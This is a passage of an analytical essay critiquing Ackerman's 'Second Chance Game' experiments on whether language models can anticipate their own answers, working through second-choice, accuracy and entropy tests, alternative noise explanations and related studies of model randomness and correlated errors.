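Ackerman sensibly makes no prediction about how picking the least plausible option would do on the accuracy test, and puts a question mark in his table. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, we can roughly predict that this strategy would do badly. Once we know that A is wrong, the chance that D is right rises from 0.05 to 0.05 / 0.50, or 10 per cent, which is well below either chance level. But the accuracy test uses the questions the model got wrong, and the model's ranking of the remaining options may be poor on exactly those. If the model ranked the right answer last, picking the least plausible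 option would be a good strategy.

The second-choice test gives a firmer verdict, because it depends only on the model's own ranking and not on which option is right. It can even detect a diluted version of the strategy. Imagine a model whose neutral change rate is 20 per cent and whose game change rate is 40 per cent, which is a normalized lift of a quarter, the best in the interim report. Suppose the whole increase comes from choosing the least plausible option on a share $q$ of the questions, while on the others the model behaves as it does after the neutral re-ask. Then

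$$q + 0.2\,(1 - q) = 0.4$$

which gives $q = 0.25$. On the other 75 per cent of the questions, context noise produces changes amounting to 15 per cent of the full set. If four in five of those changes go to the second choice, that is 12 per cent of the full set. Divided by the total change rate of 40 per cent, this is a second-choice share of 30 per cent. Every interval in the interim table lies above that, so implausible choice is an unlikely explanation of these four models' extra changes.

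There was little reason to expect the models to pick wrong answers on purpose. The message in the game says that the old answer was incorrect and asks for a different one, so a model trained to be helpful should presumably look for the right answer. None of Ackerman's prompts asks for a wrong answer outright, so we don't know how these models choose when they are trying to be wrong. Asking them to answer the same questions incorrectly would show how well they can do it, and whether DeepSeek Chat and the thinking Gemini models made similar choices in the game.

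### Why noise passes as well

A high second-choice share does not show whether the model is avoiding its first answer or just sampling at random. If we put the running example to the model again at temperature 1, half of its answers will differ from A. Of those, 60 per cent will be B, 30 per cent C and 10 per cent D. A model that identifies A, avoids it and draws from the rest would give the same proportions.

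The table below compares several strategies on questions like the running example, where the model wrongly answered A. We assume the model's probabilities are calibrated, so B is right on 60 per cent of these questions, C on 30 per cent and D on 10 per cent.

| Strategy | Answer changes | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of changed answers | Changes that go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any letter at random | 75% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
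| Pick at random on half the questions, repeat A on the rest | 37.5% | 12.5% | 33% | 33% |
| Pick D | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Draw again at temperature 1 | 50% | 23% | 46% | 60% |
| Draw again at temperature 2 | 62% | 25% | 40% | 47% |
| Avoid A, draw from the rest in proportion | 100% | 46% | 46% | 60% |
| Avoid A, take the best of the rest | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Drawing again at temperature 1 and avoiding A with a proportional draw give the same results in the last two columns. Their accuracy over all the questions is 23 and 46 per cent respectively, but only because drawing again changes the answer half as often. So the accuracy test cannot show whether a model identified its old answer. At most it repeats the evidence from the change rate, and if Ackerman counted only changed answers, it provides no evidence on this point.

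In the example, the share of changes that go to B falls as the temperature rises, from 78 per cent at temperature 0.5 to 47 per cent at 2 and 40 per cent at 4. It approaches one third but never reaches it, because B remains more likely than C or D at every temperature. With enough trials, a model that only became noisier would therefore always pass the second-choice test.

This argument treats noise as a fresh random draw. If Ackerman recorded the most probable letter in the game, as he did at baseline for models that return probabilities, an unlucky draw cannot change the answer, though the new wording still can. To become the top option, B would need to rise by 0.51 relative to A, C by 1.20 and D by 2.30, so most changes would again go to B.

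Context noise also affects the game whatever else the model is doing, and this weakens the case against random guessing. Take the same invented model, with a neutral change rate of 20 per cent and a game change rate of 40 per cent. This time, let the increase come from random guessing on a share $r$ of the questions. A guess changes the answer 75 per cent of the time, so

$$0.75\,r + 0.2\,(1 - r) = 0.4$$

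and $r$ is about 0.36. The guesses put about 9 per cent of all questions on the second choice. Context noise changes the answer on about another 13 per cent, and if four in five of those changes go to the second choice, this adds 10 per cent. The second-choice share is then roughly 19 / 40, or 48 per cent. So a model can be well above one third even though all its extra changes come from random guesses.

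The intervals for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on GPQA include 48 per cent, while the other six intervals in the interim table lie above it. The 48 per cent figure deserves little weight, because its inputs are invented and a different neutral rate would change it. But one third is clearly too low a threshold for a model that already changes some of its answers through noise.

A better comparison is the share of changes that go to the model's second choice after the neutral re-ask, which Ackerman does not report. If that share were 80 per cent after the neutral message and 50 per cent in the game, the extra changes would look a lot like guesses. If it stayed at 80 per cent while the change rate doubled, random guessing would be a poor explanation. Noise that moves answers to close competitors could still explain the result, and Ackerman addresses that separately by comparing entropy in the game with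 entropy at baseline.

The baseline probabilities could also give an expected second-choice share for each question. If the probabilities were 0.30, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22, a model that avoided its top option and drew from the rest in proportion to their probabilities would pick its second choice only 36 per cent of the time. With 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01, it would do so 95 per cent of the time. A share of 43.5 per cent might therefore be close to perfect on one set of questions and poor on another. This makes it hard to interpret the gap between GPT-4o's results on GPQA and SimpleMC. The interim report found higher baseline entropy on SimpleMC, which would normally suggest more even probabilities and lower second-choice shares, yet both GPT models had higher shares there.

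### When the second choice is only a letter

Models may prefer some letters to others regardless of what the options say. If baseline answers and right answers were spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always answered C when told that it was wrong would change 75 per cent of its answers and get 25 per cent of the questions right, just as a random guesser would.

A preference that also operates at baseline is harder to detect. For example, a model might favour A because of the question's content but rank the other three options only by letter, with earlier letters first. B is then its second choice at baseline, and in the game it moves to B whenever anything moves it away from A. Its second-choice share is 100 per cent, even though its ranking of the remaining options has nothing to do with which is best.

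The accuracy test can help here because, if right answers are evenly spread, this model's changed answers will be right only a third of the time, while a model that ranks the options by content should do better. Passing both tests is better evidence than a high second-choice share alone, as long as the accuracy test uses the correct chance level.

Shuffling the options between baseline and game would test this more directly. Suppose the text of option B moves to position D. A model that ranked that text second should now switch to D, while a model with a habit of switching to the letter B should still choose B. But reordering alone can change which of the leading options a model picks, so the neutral re-ask would need the same shuffle. Otherwise, the extra switching between close competitors would look like a response to the message.

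### Models with no real second choice

Some models put nearly all their probability on their final letter, so which letter ranks second means very little. If A has 0.9997 and the other letters have about 0.0001 each, a tiny difference decides the second choice. The model might still avoid A and choose sensibly among the rest, but the baseline probabilities would be a poor guide to which letter it chooses.

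This may explain most of the failures in the final paper. Ackerman observes that models in thinking mode tend to give very low-entropy answers even at temperature 1, because they have settled on an answer before they write the letter. Four of the five failures on the second-choice test came from thinking models. With thinking off, the same Gemini models passed wherever they had a significant lift, which was on both question sets for Gemini 2.5 Flash and on GPQA for Flash Lite. DeepSeek Chat's failure on SimpleMC needs another explanation.

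A thinking model may have a second choice that the letter probabilities don't capture. Suppose its reasoning leads to A in 60 of 100 runs, to B in 30 and to C in 10, and it gives the final letter a probability of 0.999 every time. On a run that ends in A, the letter with the second-highest probability could easily be D. If the model then switched to B in the game, Ackerman's test would count this as a miss, even though B is the answer it reaches second most often.

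Repeated runs would solve this problem, since a researcher could rank the options by how often the model picks each one and use that ranking in the second-choice test. Ackerman already has such frequencies for the smaller Claude models. Thinking models would take more compute, because they write out their reasoning on every run.

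## Has the model only become noisier?

A model that switches from its first choice to its second may have avoided the first, or its decision may have become less stable. Ackerman tries to distinguish the two using entropy. If a model responds to the request for a different answer by choosing more randomly, it should spread its probabilities more evenly over the four letters in the game than at baseline, and its entropy should rise. In the running example, doubling the temperature raises the entropy from 1.14 to 1.31 nats.

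The test works only for multiple-choice questions and models that return token probabilities. Ackerman predicts that added noise would raise entropy, but makes no prediction about how self-modelling, random choice or implausible choice would affect it.

### What happened to the entropies

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* gives the average change in entropy from baseline to game, in nats, with intervals in brackets:

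| Model | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.390 (−0.508 to −0.272) | −0.197 (−0.266 to −0.128) |
| GPT-4o | −0.157 (−0.201 to −0.113) | −0.072 (−0.106 to −0.039) |
| Grok 3 | +0.102 (0.059 to 0.144) | +0.180 (0.133 to 0.226) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.193 (0.123 to 0.263) | +0.296 (0.230 to 0.363) |

None of the eight intervals includes zero. The two GPT models became more decided in the game, and the other two became less decided.

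In the final paper, Ackerman draws a conclusion about entropy only where a model had a significant lift and passed the accuracy and second-choice tests. Fourteen results met those conditions, and entropy was higher in the game in seven of them. Those seven were Grok 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the non-thinking Gemini 2.5 Flash on both question sets, and Gemini 2.0 Flash on SimpleMC. The other seven, which showed no rise, were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on both sets, and the non-thinking Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on GPQA.

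Most of the models whose entropy rose in the game showed no rise after the neutral re-ask. The two prompts differ by only a few words, so Ackerman suggests that these models may be adding variability strategically, to make up for being unable to model themselves. But he also doubts that a model can add noise on purpose, and suggests that the game's prompt, with its fake history and missing answer, may just be confusing.

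But the neutral re-ask has the same fake history and the same gap, so these alone can't explain the difference. It lacks the claim that the old answer was wrong and the demand for a different one. If something in the game confuses the models, it is probably this demand, because it refers to an answer they cannot see.

### Avoiding an answer also changes the entropy

We can use made-up probabilities to work out how successful avoidance would change entropy, which Ackerman doesn't do. If the model in the running example removes A and keeps the other options in proportion, B has a probability of 0.60, C 0.30 and D 0.10, and entropy falls from 1.14 to 0.90 nats.

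When the model is confident, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003, the entropy is only 0.16 nats. If it removes the first option, the others become 0.67, 0.23 and 0.10, and the entropy rises to 0.84. The model has done the same thing in both cases, and done it perfectly. Entropy rises on the confident question because the removed option held nearly all the probability, and the probability is spread much more evenly over the options that remain.

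We can find where the effect changes sign. Write $p$ for the probability of the baseline answer, $R$ for the entropy of the other options once the model has removed it, and $h(p)$ for the entropy of a two-way split between $p$ and $1-p$. The baseline entropy is then

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,R$$

and avoidance changes it by

$$R - H = p\,R - h(p)$$

If the other options are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, as in the running example, $R$ is 0.90 and the two terms balance when $p$ is about 0.69. Avoidance lowers the entropy on questions where the model was less confident than that and raises it where the model was more confident.

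So a rise in entropy does not refute self-modelling. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash could have had higher entropy in the game because they often avoided answers they had been sure of. The average over a question set depends on how many of the questions the model is confident about, and Ackerman's test does not account for this.

A fall is also hard to interpret. It is evidence against the model having evened out its probabilities overall, but it need not come from avoidance. The model could have kept all its old answers and put more probability on the likeliest ones, as it would at a lower temperature.

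The size of GPT-4.1's fall suggests that something like this happened. Removing one option and keeping the rest in proportion can lower the entropy by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and it reaches that maximum only when two options had half the probability each. The best normalized lift in the interim report was a quarter. If we read this as the share of questions on which the model avoided its old answer, avoidance could have lowered the average entropy by at most 0.17 nats. GPT-4.1's average entropy on GPQA fell by 0.39 nats, and even the smallest fall in the interval is 0.27. On this reading, the model must also have settled more firmly on one option, either a new answer or the old one.

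The neutral re-ask would be a useful comparison here too. If GPT-4.1's entropy fell about as far after the message about a lost response, the instruction to change didn't cause most of the fall.

### Flattening the probabilities and shifting the scores

"Noise" can mean two things here, and they affect the game differently. One is flattening, which makes the model's probabilities more even. Raising the temperature does this, and so does mixing the probabilities with an even split. An equal mix changes the running example to 0.375, 0.275, 0.20 and 0.15, and A is still the most likely answer.

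Flattening therefore changes which letter a decoder might draw, but not which letter is most probable. The models in the interim report played at temperature 0, and in the final paper Ackerman recorded the most probable letter at baseline where he could. If he did the same in the game, flattening cannot explain any of the changed answers, however much the entropy rose.

Gemini 2.0 Flash may have become noisier without shifting toward different answers. Its entropy on GPQA rose by 0.193 nats in the interim report, but it had no significant lift on that set in the final paper. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two results come from different versions of the analysis.

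The other kind of noise, which includes context noise, shifts the scores of individual options up or down and can change the top option. Suppose the game's wording raises A's score by 1 on half of the questions like the running example and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Where the score rises, A's probability rises to 0.73 and the entropy falls to 0.82 nats. Where the score drops, A's probability falls to 0.27, B becomes the top option at 0.44, and the entropy is 1.24. The model has now changed half of its answers, always to its second choice, and its average entropy has fallen from 1.14 to 1.03. It would do well on the second-choice test and the entropy test without having any information about its earlier answers.

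On the confident question, shifts of the same size change no answers and raise the average entropy slightly, from 0.16 to 0.20 nats. Over a set with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average would still fall a little. So score shifts can raise or lower the average entropy, depending on the questions. The entropy test is sensitive to flattening, which can't change the answer when the top option is taken as the answer. It can easily miss noise that does change answers.

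According to the interim report, the best evidence for self-modelling comes from GPT-4.1, which moved to its second choice and lowered the probability of the other candidates. The report calls this pattern inconsistent with the other explanations, but random shifts produce much the same pattern in the example above.

### How far could random shifts go?

The neutral re-ask already includes some context noise, so noise explains a lift only if the shifts are larger in the game. We can estimate how much larger they would have to be. If random shifts follow a Gumbel distribution, each option comes out on top exactly as often as the decoder would draw it at a temperature equal to the scale of the shifts, which is a standard result in probability. We used this to calculate the following figures for an imaginary question set in which half the questions are like the running example and half are like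 the confident one, assuming that shifts in the neutral re-ask have a scale of 0.5.

| Scale of the shifts | Answers changed | Changes that go to the second choice | Normalized lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (neutral re-ask) | 16% | 78% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 42% | 48% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 58% | 41% | 0.50 |

Noise could produce a small lift without much trouble. A lift of one half, the best in the final paper, would need shifts eight times as large as in the neutral re-ask, and by then the model's new answers would be close to random. A large lift together with a high second-choice share is therefore hard to explain by random shifts, even though neither result rules them out alone. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 moved to their second choice in more than 70 per cent of their changes on SimpleMC, so noise of this kind would be a good explanation only if their lifts on that set were small. (A different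 mix of questions would change all these figures.)

Direct evidence shows that a change of wording can move a settled model from one answer to another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used GPT-4o to simulate people answering opinion surveys. They described an imaginary respondent to the model and asked it the same question 50 times. In 57 per cent of cases, the model gave the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 1.

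When they then varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description, the entropy of the answers across calls rose by 0.417 nats. When they varied only white space, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt, it rose by 0.003 nats. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added 0.069 nats.

Jang and colleagues' entropy measures how much a model's answers vary from one prompt to another, while Ackerman's measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible answers to a single prompt. A model can put nearly all its probability on one answer each time, so that its entropy within each prompt is close to zero, and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Jang and colleagues don't know why rewording changes such a model's top answer.

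Their control also makes the small difference in wording between the game and the neutral re-ask less reassuring. The words that differ carry the whole meaning of the message, and in this experiment changes in meaning had far more effect than cosmetic changes.

### The questions most likely to change

Random shifts, like other context noise, should mainly change uncertain answers. Shifts of scale 1 would change half of a model's answers to questions like the running example, but only 3 per cent of its answers to questions like the confident one.

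Ackerman reports that, in every model he could examine, the higher the entropy of a baseline answer, the more likely the model was to change it in the game.

The interim report gives the opposite sign. It calls baseline uncertainty a "*negative* predictor of change", which would mean that the models mostly changed their confident answers. This may be a slip, because the report uses the result to argue that the models simulate themselves differently from humans, and a person who mentally reran the first test would also change their confident answers most. The final paper makes the same argument with a positive sign, which does support it.

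A positive relationship fits noise well, but it also fits a model that knows its old answer and keeps the answers it strongly believes. To tell these apart, we would need to know how the extra changes are split between confident and close questions. Moderate noise can add many changes on close questions and almost none on confident ones. If a model often changed answers that had a probability of 0.97 at baseline, but rarely changed them after the neutral re-ask, random shifts would be a poor explanation. Ackerman reports the direction of the relationship but doesn't report the lift separately for confident and uncertain questions.

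Thinking models need a separate check, because the entropy of their final letter could stay close to zero even if the answer changed from run to run.

### Can a model be random on purpose?

Ackerman's suggestion that some models add variability strategically depends on their ability to do so. In several experiments, models asked to be random have mostly done badly.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each probability. When they asked for "1" 45 per cent of the time, the model gave that answer in 2 of the 100 calls. The share of "1" answers stayed near zero until the requested probability reached 50 per cent, then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Setting the temperature to 2, the maximum allowed, made essentially no difference, and seven other models showed the same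 jump.

Yang and Zhang gave five language models a genetics problem in which the best policy was to choose one gene 40 per cent of the time and a second gene 60 per cent of the time. All five worked out this policy but then chose the second gene almost every time.

Models did better when they gave several answers in one reply. If the requested share of "1" was just under half, a model typically answered "0" first and then "1", apparently to compensate. But this kind of variety depends on seeing the earlier answer, which the Second Chance Game hides.

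Jang and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o, one of the models in Ackerman's study. They asked it to choose A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30, and it chose A in all 200 calls, but it gave the correct figures when they asked it to describe the distribution. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent.

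The cause is the large gap between the options' scores. On some of these tasks the top two scores were more than 14 apart, and Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70–30 split would then require a temperature of about 17. Training models to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. In all three model families that Jang's team compared, the instruction-trained version was further from the requested distributions than the version before that training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared the full probability distributions that models gave for random numbers, and in all 15 usable pairs of models the probabilities were less even after instruction training.

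Newer models have not solved this. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) collected 448 tasks that call for a random outcome and drew 100 samples from each model on each task. A model succeeded on a task if a statistical test found no difference between its samples and the true distribution. GPT-5.4 succeeded on about 15 per cent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 5 per cent. No model reached 40 per cent, and letting models reason first helped only somewhat. The paper also cites earlier work in which frontier models could make a suitable choice when given a random number but not unaided, and the Second Chance Game does not give them one.

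These results make deliberate randomizing look unlikely, but Ackerman's suggestion doesn't require a model to randomize accurately. A model can be very bad at producing a 70–30 split and still become slightly less decided when the prompt calls for it. *Certain but not Probable?* compared the entropy of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek on ten tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a card, with and without a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The figures here are converted from the paper's bits to nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). The word "fair" raised GPT-4.1's entropy on the die from about 0.19 to 0.31 nats, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. Asking for a card at random raised its entropy by about 0.7 nats. But on rock, paper, scissors, the added phrase lowered GPT-4.1's entropy by about 0.4 nats, and DeepSeek's entropy on the card task also fell.

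These averages come from only five samples per prompt, but the changes are as large as the rises of 0.1 to 0.3 nats in Ackerman's game. So a prompt asking for something different may have made Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash less certain in their answers. It is much more doubtful that they did this as a strategy, since this kind of noise would not have helped them if only the most probable letter counted.

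The experiments on randomness also weaken the case that a fall in entropy is a sign of self-modelling. A model trying to guess at random in the game might settle firmly on a favourite, as GPT-4o did with 42, and this would lower its entropy. The main evidence that the GPT models were not doing this is that they so often moved to their second choice.

### Does an odd prompt raise the entropy by itself?

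If the models didn't add noise on purpose, the message itself may have made their answers noisier. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied how unexpected text affects a model's entropy, mainly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. It measured the surprise of each token the model read as $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model had given that token beforehand. In the running example, an A would have a surprise of 0.69 nats and a D would have 3.00.

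They took a fixed piece of text, added one token chosen from various places in the model's ranking, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. Writing $S$ for the surprise of the added token, $H$ for the entropy before it and $\Delta H$ for the change in entropy, they found approximately

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than the model should have expected. It is about 1.6 for the D and about −0.4 for the A, so the model should be less certain after reading the D. The slope $a$ was similar in a chat and in ordinary web text. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in a chat, so in a chat the entropy tended to fall even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

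To test whether surprise causes this change, Asvin G. and Lindsey also found patterns of activity inside the model that tracked how surprising the latest token was, and altered that activity directly. Pushing it towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing it towards low surprise reduced the entropy.

Another of their experiments is closer to the game. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its reply for it with "Haggis is". The entropy of the text that followed was higher than when they asked about haggis directly. This held for all eight topics they tried. A version of the model without chat training showed the opposite effect. They conclude that the chat model had in effect already chosen a topic, and that the inserted opening conflicted with that choice.

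An unexpected message could therefore plausibly raise a model's entropy with no strategy involved, but it's less clear that this happened in the Second Chance Game. The neutral message, "Your response was lost in transmission", is probably stranger to read in a chat than "Your answer was incorrect". If strange wording were enough to raise entropy, we would expect the neutral message to have at least as much effect, yet most of the models whose entropy rose in the game showed no rise after it.

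The message about an incorrect answer might surprise a model in another way, by contradicting its belief that it had been right. Entropy should then rise most on the questions where the model was most confident, but successful avoidance has the same effect. A model could also be surprised in this way if it only sensed that the question was easy for it, without knowing which letter it had chosen.

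The comparison with the Llama model also has limits. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy over every possible token, immediately after the surprising token or across a long passage of text, while Ackerman measured it over four letters at the end of a full message. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the internal signal of surprise changes the output, that their prompts were simple, and that the models they compared were well behind the frontier. A researcher could get closer to an answer by running both of Ackerman's messages through an open model, measuring the surprise of each message, and checking whether it predicts the rise in entropy on the answer letter.

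## Which models passed, and could they have done so without knowing themselves?

Ackerman combines the tests of accuracy, second choice and entropy in a process of elimination. He considers four strategies that could raise a model's change rate in the Second Chance Game, and works out what each predicts:

| Strategy | Accuracy above chance on questions missed at baseline | Moves to second choice more often than chance | Entropy higher than at baseline |
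|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | No | No | ? |
| Choose an implausible option | ? | No | ? |
| Add random noise | ? | ? | Yes |
| Self-modelling | ? | Yes | ? |

A question mark means that Ackerman makes no prediction. Self-modelling has two question marks, and its only firm prediction is that the model will tend to move to its second choice. This distinguishes it from random and implausible choice, but not from noise, which has a question mark in the same column, so only the entropy test can rule out noise. No result in the table is unique to self-modelling, so the only evidence for it is that a model doesn't behave as the other three strategies predict.

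### The results for twelve models

Here are the combined results from Ackerman's summary. Once a model fails a test, he leaves the rest blank, so each failing model is listed with a single reason.

| Model | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Passed all | Passed all |
| GPT-4o | Passed all | Passed all |
| GPT-4o mini | Passed all | Passed all |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, non-thinking | Passed all | No significant lift |
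| Grok 3 | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Qwen 3 | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No significant lift | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Second choice not above chance | Second choice not above chance |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, thinking | Second choice not above chance | Second choice not above chance |
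| DeepSeek Chat | No significant lift | Second choice not above chance |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant lift | No significant lift |

Three of the four tests require a positive finding, but a model passes the entropy test if Ackerman finds no significant rise, which can happen because there are too few data. This isn't a worry for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, whose entropy clearly fell on both question sets in the interim report, but GPT-4o mini and Flash Lite may have passed this way, since the summary records only that no rise was found. If their results were as uncertain as GPT-4.1's on GPQA, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.12 nats either side, the test would miss a real rise as large as Grok 3's, 0.10 nats, about six times in ten.

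Flash Lite's lift was also significant on one question set but not on the other. The two lifts may differ only slightly and fall on either side of the significance threshold.

### Does post-training explain the pattern?

The three models that passed on both sets all come from OpenAI. Ackerman suggests that post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, may help instil self-modelling. GPT-4o mini is a small model, so size alone is a poor explanation.

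The pattern is unlikely to be pure luck. If three of the twelve rows had passed at random, the chance that they would be exactly the three OpenAI rows is 1 in 220. But Ackerman noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and models from one developer are not independent, since they may share training data and design as well as post-training.

The pattern also depends only on the entropy test. Grok 3, Qwen 3 and the non-thinking Gemini 2.5 Flash passed every other test on both sets. Successful avoidance tends to raise entropy where a model was confident and lower it where it was not, so the OpenAI models might differ from these three only in how confident they were initially. Comparing baseline entropies between developers would be a quick way to check this. GPT-5 would have been a useful addition, but it returned no token probabilities and is missing from the summary, as are the larger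 Claude models.

### Is this a different skill from judging confidence?

Ackerman calls the ability to anticipate and adjust one's output "a separate and rarer skill than assessing confidence". His evidence is that different models do well in the two games. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4.1 shows the strongest evidence of self-modelling but is "curiously deficient" at judging its confidence compared with GPT-4o. DeepSeek Chat shows the reverse, with significant results for confidence judgement on all four question sets but no significant lift on GPQA in the final paper.

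Grok 3 came closest to stating the hidden answer when it remarked, in the Delegate Game, on what it would have said. One question asked when an update to the video game Terraria introduced sawmills. Grok 3's baseline answer was 16 May 2011, with an average token probability of 0.74, and it gave the same date in its remark. It also repeated its baseline answer to a question about a sports club, whose name had an average token probability of 0.62. But on a question where its baseline answer, Francisco Tamburini, had a probability of only 0.29, it said it would have answered Carlos Thays.

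On the long science answers, the remarks rarely matched word for word but often had the same gist. Yet Grok 3's change rate did not rise on either short-answer set. Ackerman thinks this may reflect the difference between attending to an internal state and using it.

Another possible reason is that Grok 3 knew which answer to avoid but had no other answer to give. It did have a significant lift on the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, although its entropy rose. Those versions supply the alternatives, but without them a model that would have said 16 May 2011 has to think of another date. This can't be a general rule, because Ackerman found no significant difference between the formats across all the models.

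The contrast between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o may also have explanations other than a difference in self-knowledge. According to the interim report, GPT-4.1 tends to be "either confidently wrong or uncertainly right", so even if it could read its own confidence perfectly, it would often delegate the wrong questions. OpenAI's models were also biased towards answering rather than delegating, which could hide any self-knowledge they have. This bias was significant in 15 of 16 combinations of model, question set and format.

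Two measures of confidence can disagree almost as much as Ackerman's two games do. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models, asking each after most of its answers whether to keep or withdraw the answer. GPT-5.4 withdrew wrong answers 27.9 percentage points more often than right ones. In a separate task, models could answer directly, request a hint for half the credit, or decline to answer for a quarter of the credit. GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6 per cent of the time. It could apparently judge an answer after giving it, but made little use of that ability when deciding whether to answer directly.

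Across all 20 models, the correlation between these two measures was only 0.17, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.57. The interval is far too wide to show that the measures are independent, but the low correlation suggests that models' rankings depend heavily on the task. Ackerman's evidence of a separate skill is therefore suggestive at best.

### What about the models of 2026?

No one appears to have published a rerun of the Second Chance Game on models released in 2026. Cacioli cites Ackerman's work and tests Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only on confidence judgements.

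*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) comes a little closer. It tested 28 models on short stories in which the model is a character in a room. Other characters put objects in containers and move them, and people come and go. The model learns that it will have to name the contents of one container, and can either ask a teammate, which loses it half a point, or pass. It should ask if it left the room while others stayed behind, since they may have changed the contents, and pass if it saw everything.

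No model did notably better than chance when it had to choose an action without first writing out any reasoning, and newer models did no better than older ones. The same models could often tell when a teammate lacked information. In a follow-up with a few of the models, the average score on their own knowledge was 53.2 per cent, compared with 50 for always choosing the same action. The score rose to 91.9 per cent when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each character knew, so the models understood the rules and the pay-offs.

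GPT-4o passed every test in the Second Chance Game but correctly answered only 62.5 per cent of direct questions about its own knowledge in these stories. The two results are compatible, because the stories require the model to keep track of what happened to a character called "you", while the game requires it to know how it answers a question. But passing the game doesn't show that a model can represent itself in general.

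### What is left after elimination

Suppose that before seeing any results, we give self-modelling a probability of 20 per cent, the three rival strategies 60 per cent between them, and explanations we haven't considered the remaining 20 per cent. If a model's results rule out all three rivals, self-modelling and the unconsidered explanations both rise to 50 per cent, so the results don't favour one over the other. To favour self-modelling, we need a result that it predicts and the other explanations don't, so it helps to identify some of them. There are at least three that Ackerman's tests might not rule out.

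### The obvious answer is wrong for anyone

A model might infer from the message that the question is a trap. It could reason that most people or models would answer A and that somebody has apparently answered wrongly, so A is probably wrong. It can do this without considering what it would have said itself.

This can be perfectly good reasoning. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability that option $i$ is right, and $c_i$ the share of respondents who choose it. If respondents know nothing about the right answer beyond what the model knows, then after learning that one of them was wrong, the model should believe

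$$P(i \text{ is right} \mid \text{the respondent was wrong}) = \frac{p_i\,(1-c_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,(1-c_j)}$$

The probabilities in the running example are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If 90 per cent of respondents say A, 5 per cent say B, 3 per cent say C and 2 per cent say D, the new probabilities are 0.09 for A, 0.54 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.09 for D. The model moves to its second choice, B, which is now the most likely to be right. If it assigns these probabilities to the letters, its entropy is 1.13 nats, compared with 1.14 before. A model that reasoned like this could pass all four tests on such questions while knowing only how other respondents behave.

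Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

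An outsider could therefore often guess which answer a model should avoid. Two models might both be right on 35 per cent of a question set and both wrong on another 35 per cent, with only one right on the remaining 30. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both miss, their answers match on 56 per cent of the whole set. The second model could identify the first one's answer that often by assuming it matched its own. Ackerman's best normalized lift, about one half, is no higher than this.

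The short-answer results, however, are some evidence against this explanation. An obscure factual question has many possible wrong answers, so there should often be no obvious mistake to avoid, yet Ackerman found no significant drop in lift. This evidence is weak because he could have missed a real difference and didn't run the second-choice and entropy tests on short answers.

It is also hard for a model to separate the obvious answer from its own, because its best guess about what others would say may be its own first answer. If it uses that answer to infer what it said before, rather than concluding only that the answer is a popular mistake, this is self-modelling, even if the model knows itself no better than an outsider does.

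Ackerman's existing data could help separate the two explanations, because all the models answered the same questions. A researcher could pick out the questions on which few other models gave a model's baseline answer, then compare how often that model changed its answer in the game and after the neutral re-ask. On these questions, the game should still raise the change rate if the model knows its own answers, but should raise it little if the model only avoids popular ones. Another check is to tell the model that a different model's answer was incorrect. If the change rate stayed the same, the model would probably be drawing a conclusion about the question. Kumaran and colleagues changed the label on a visible answer in this way, which strongly affected how often Gemma abandoned that answer.

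### A learned reaction to the word "incorrect"

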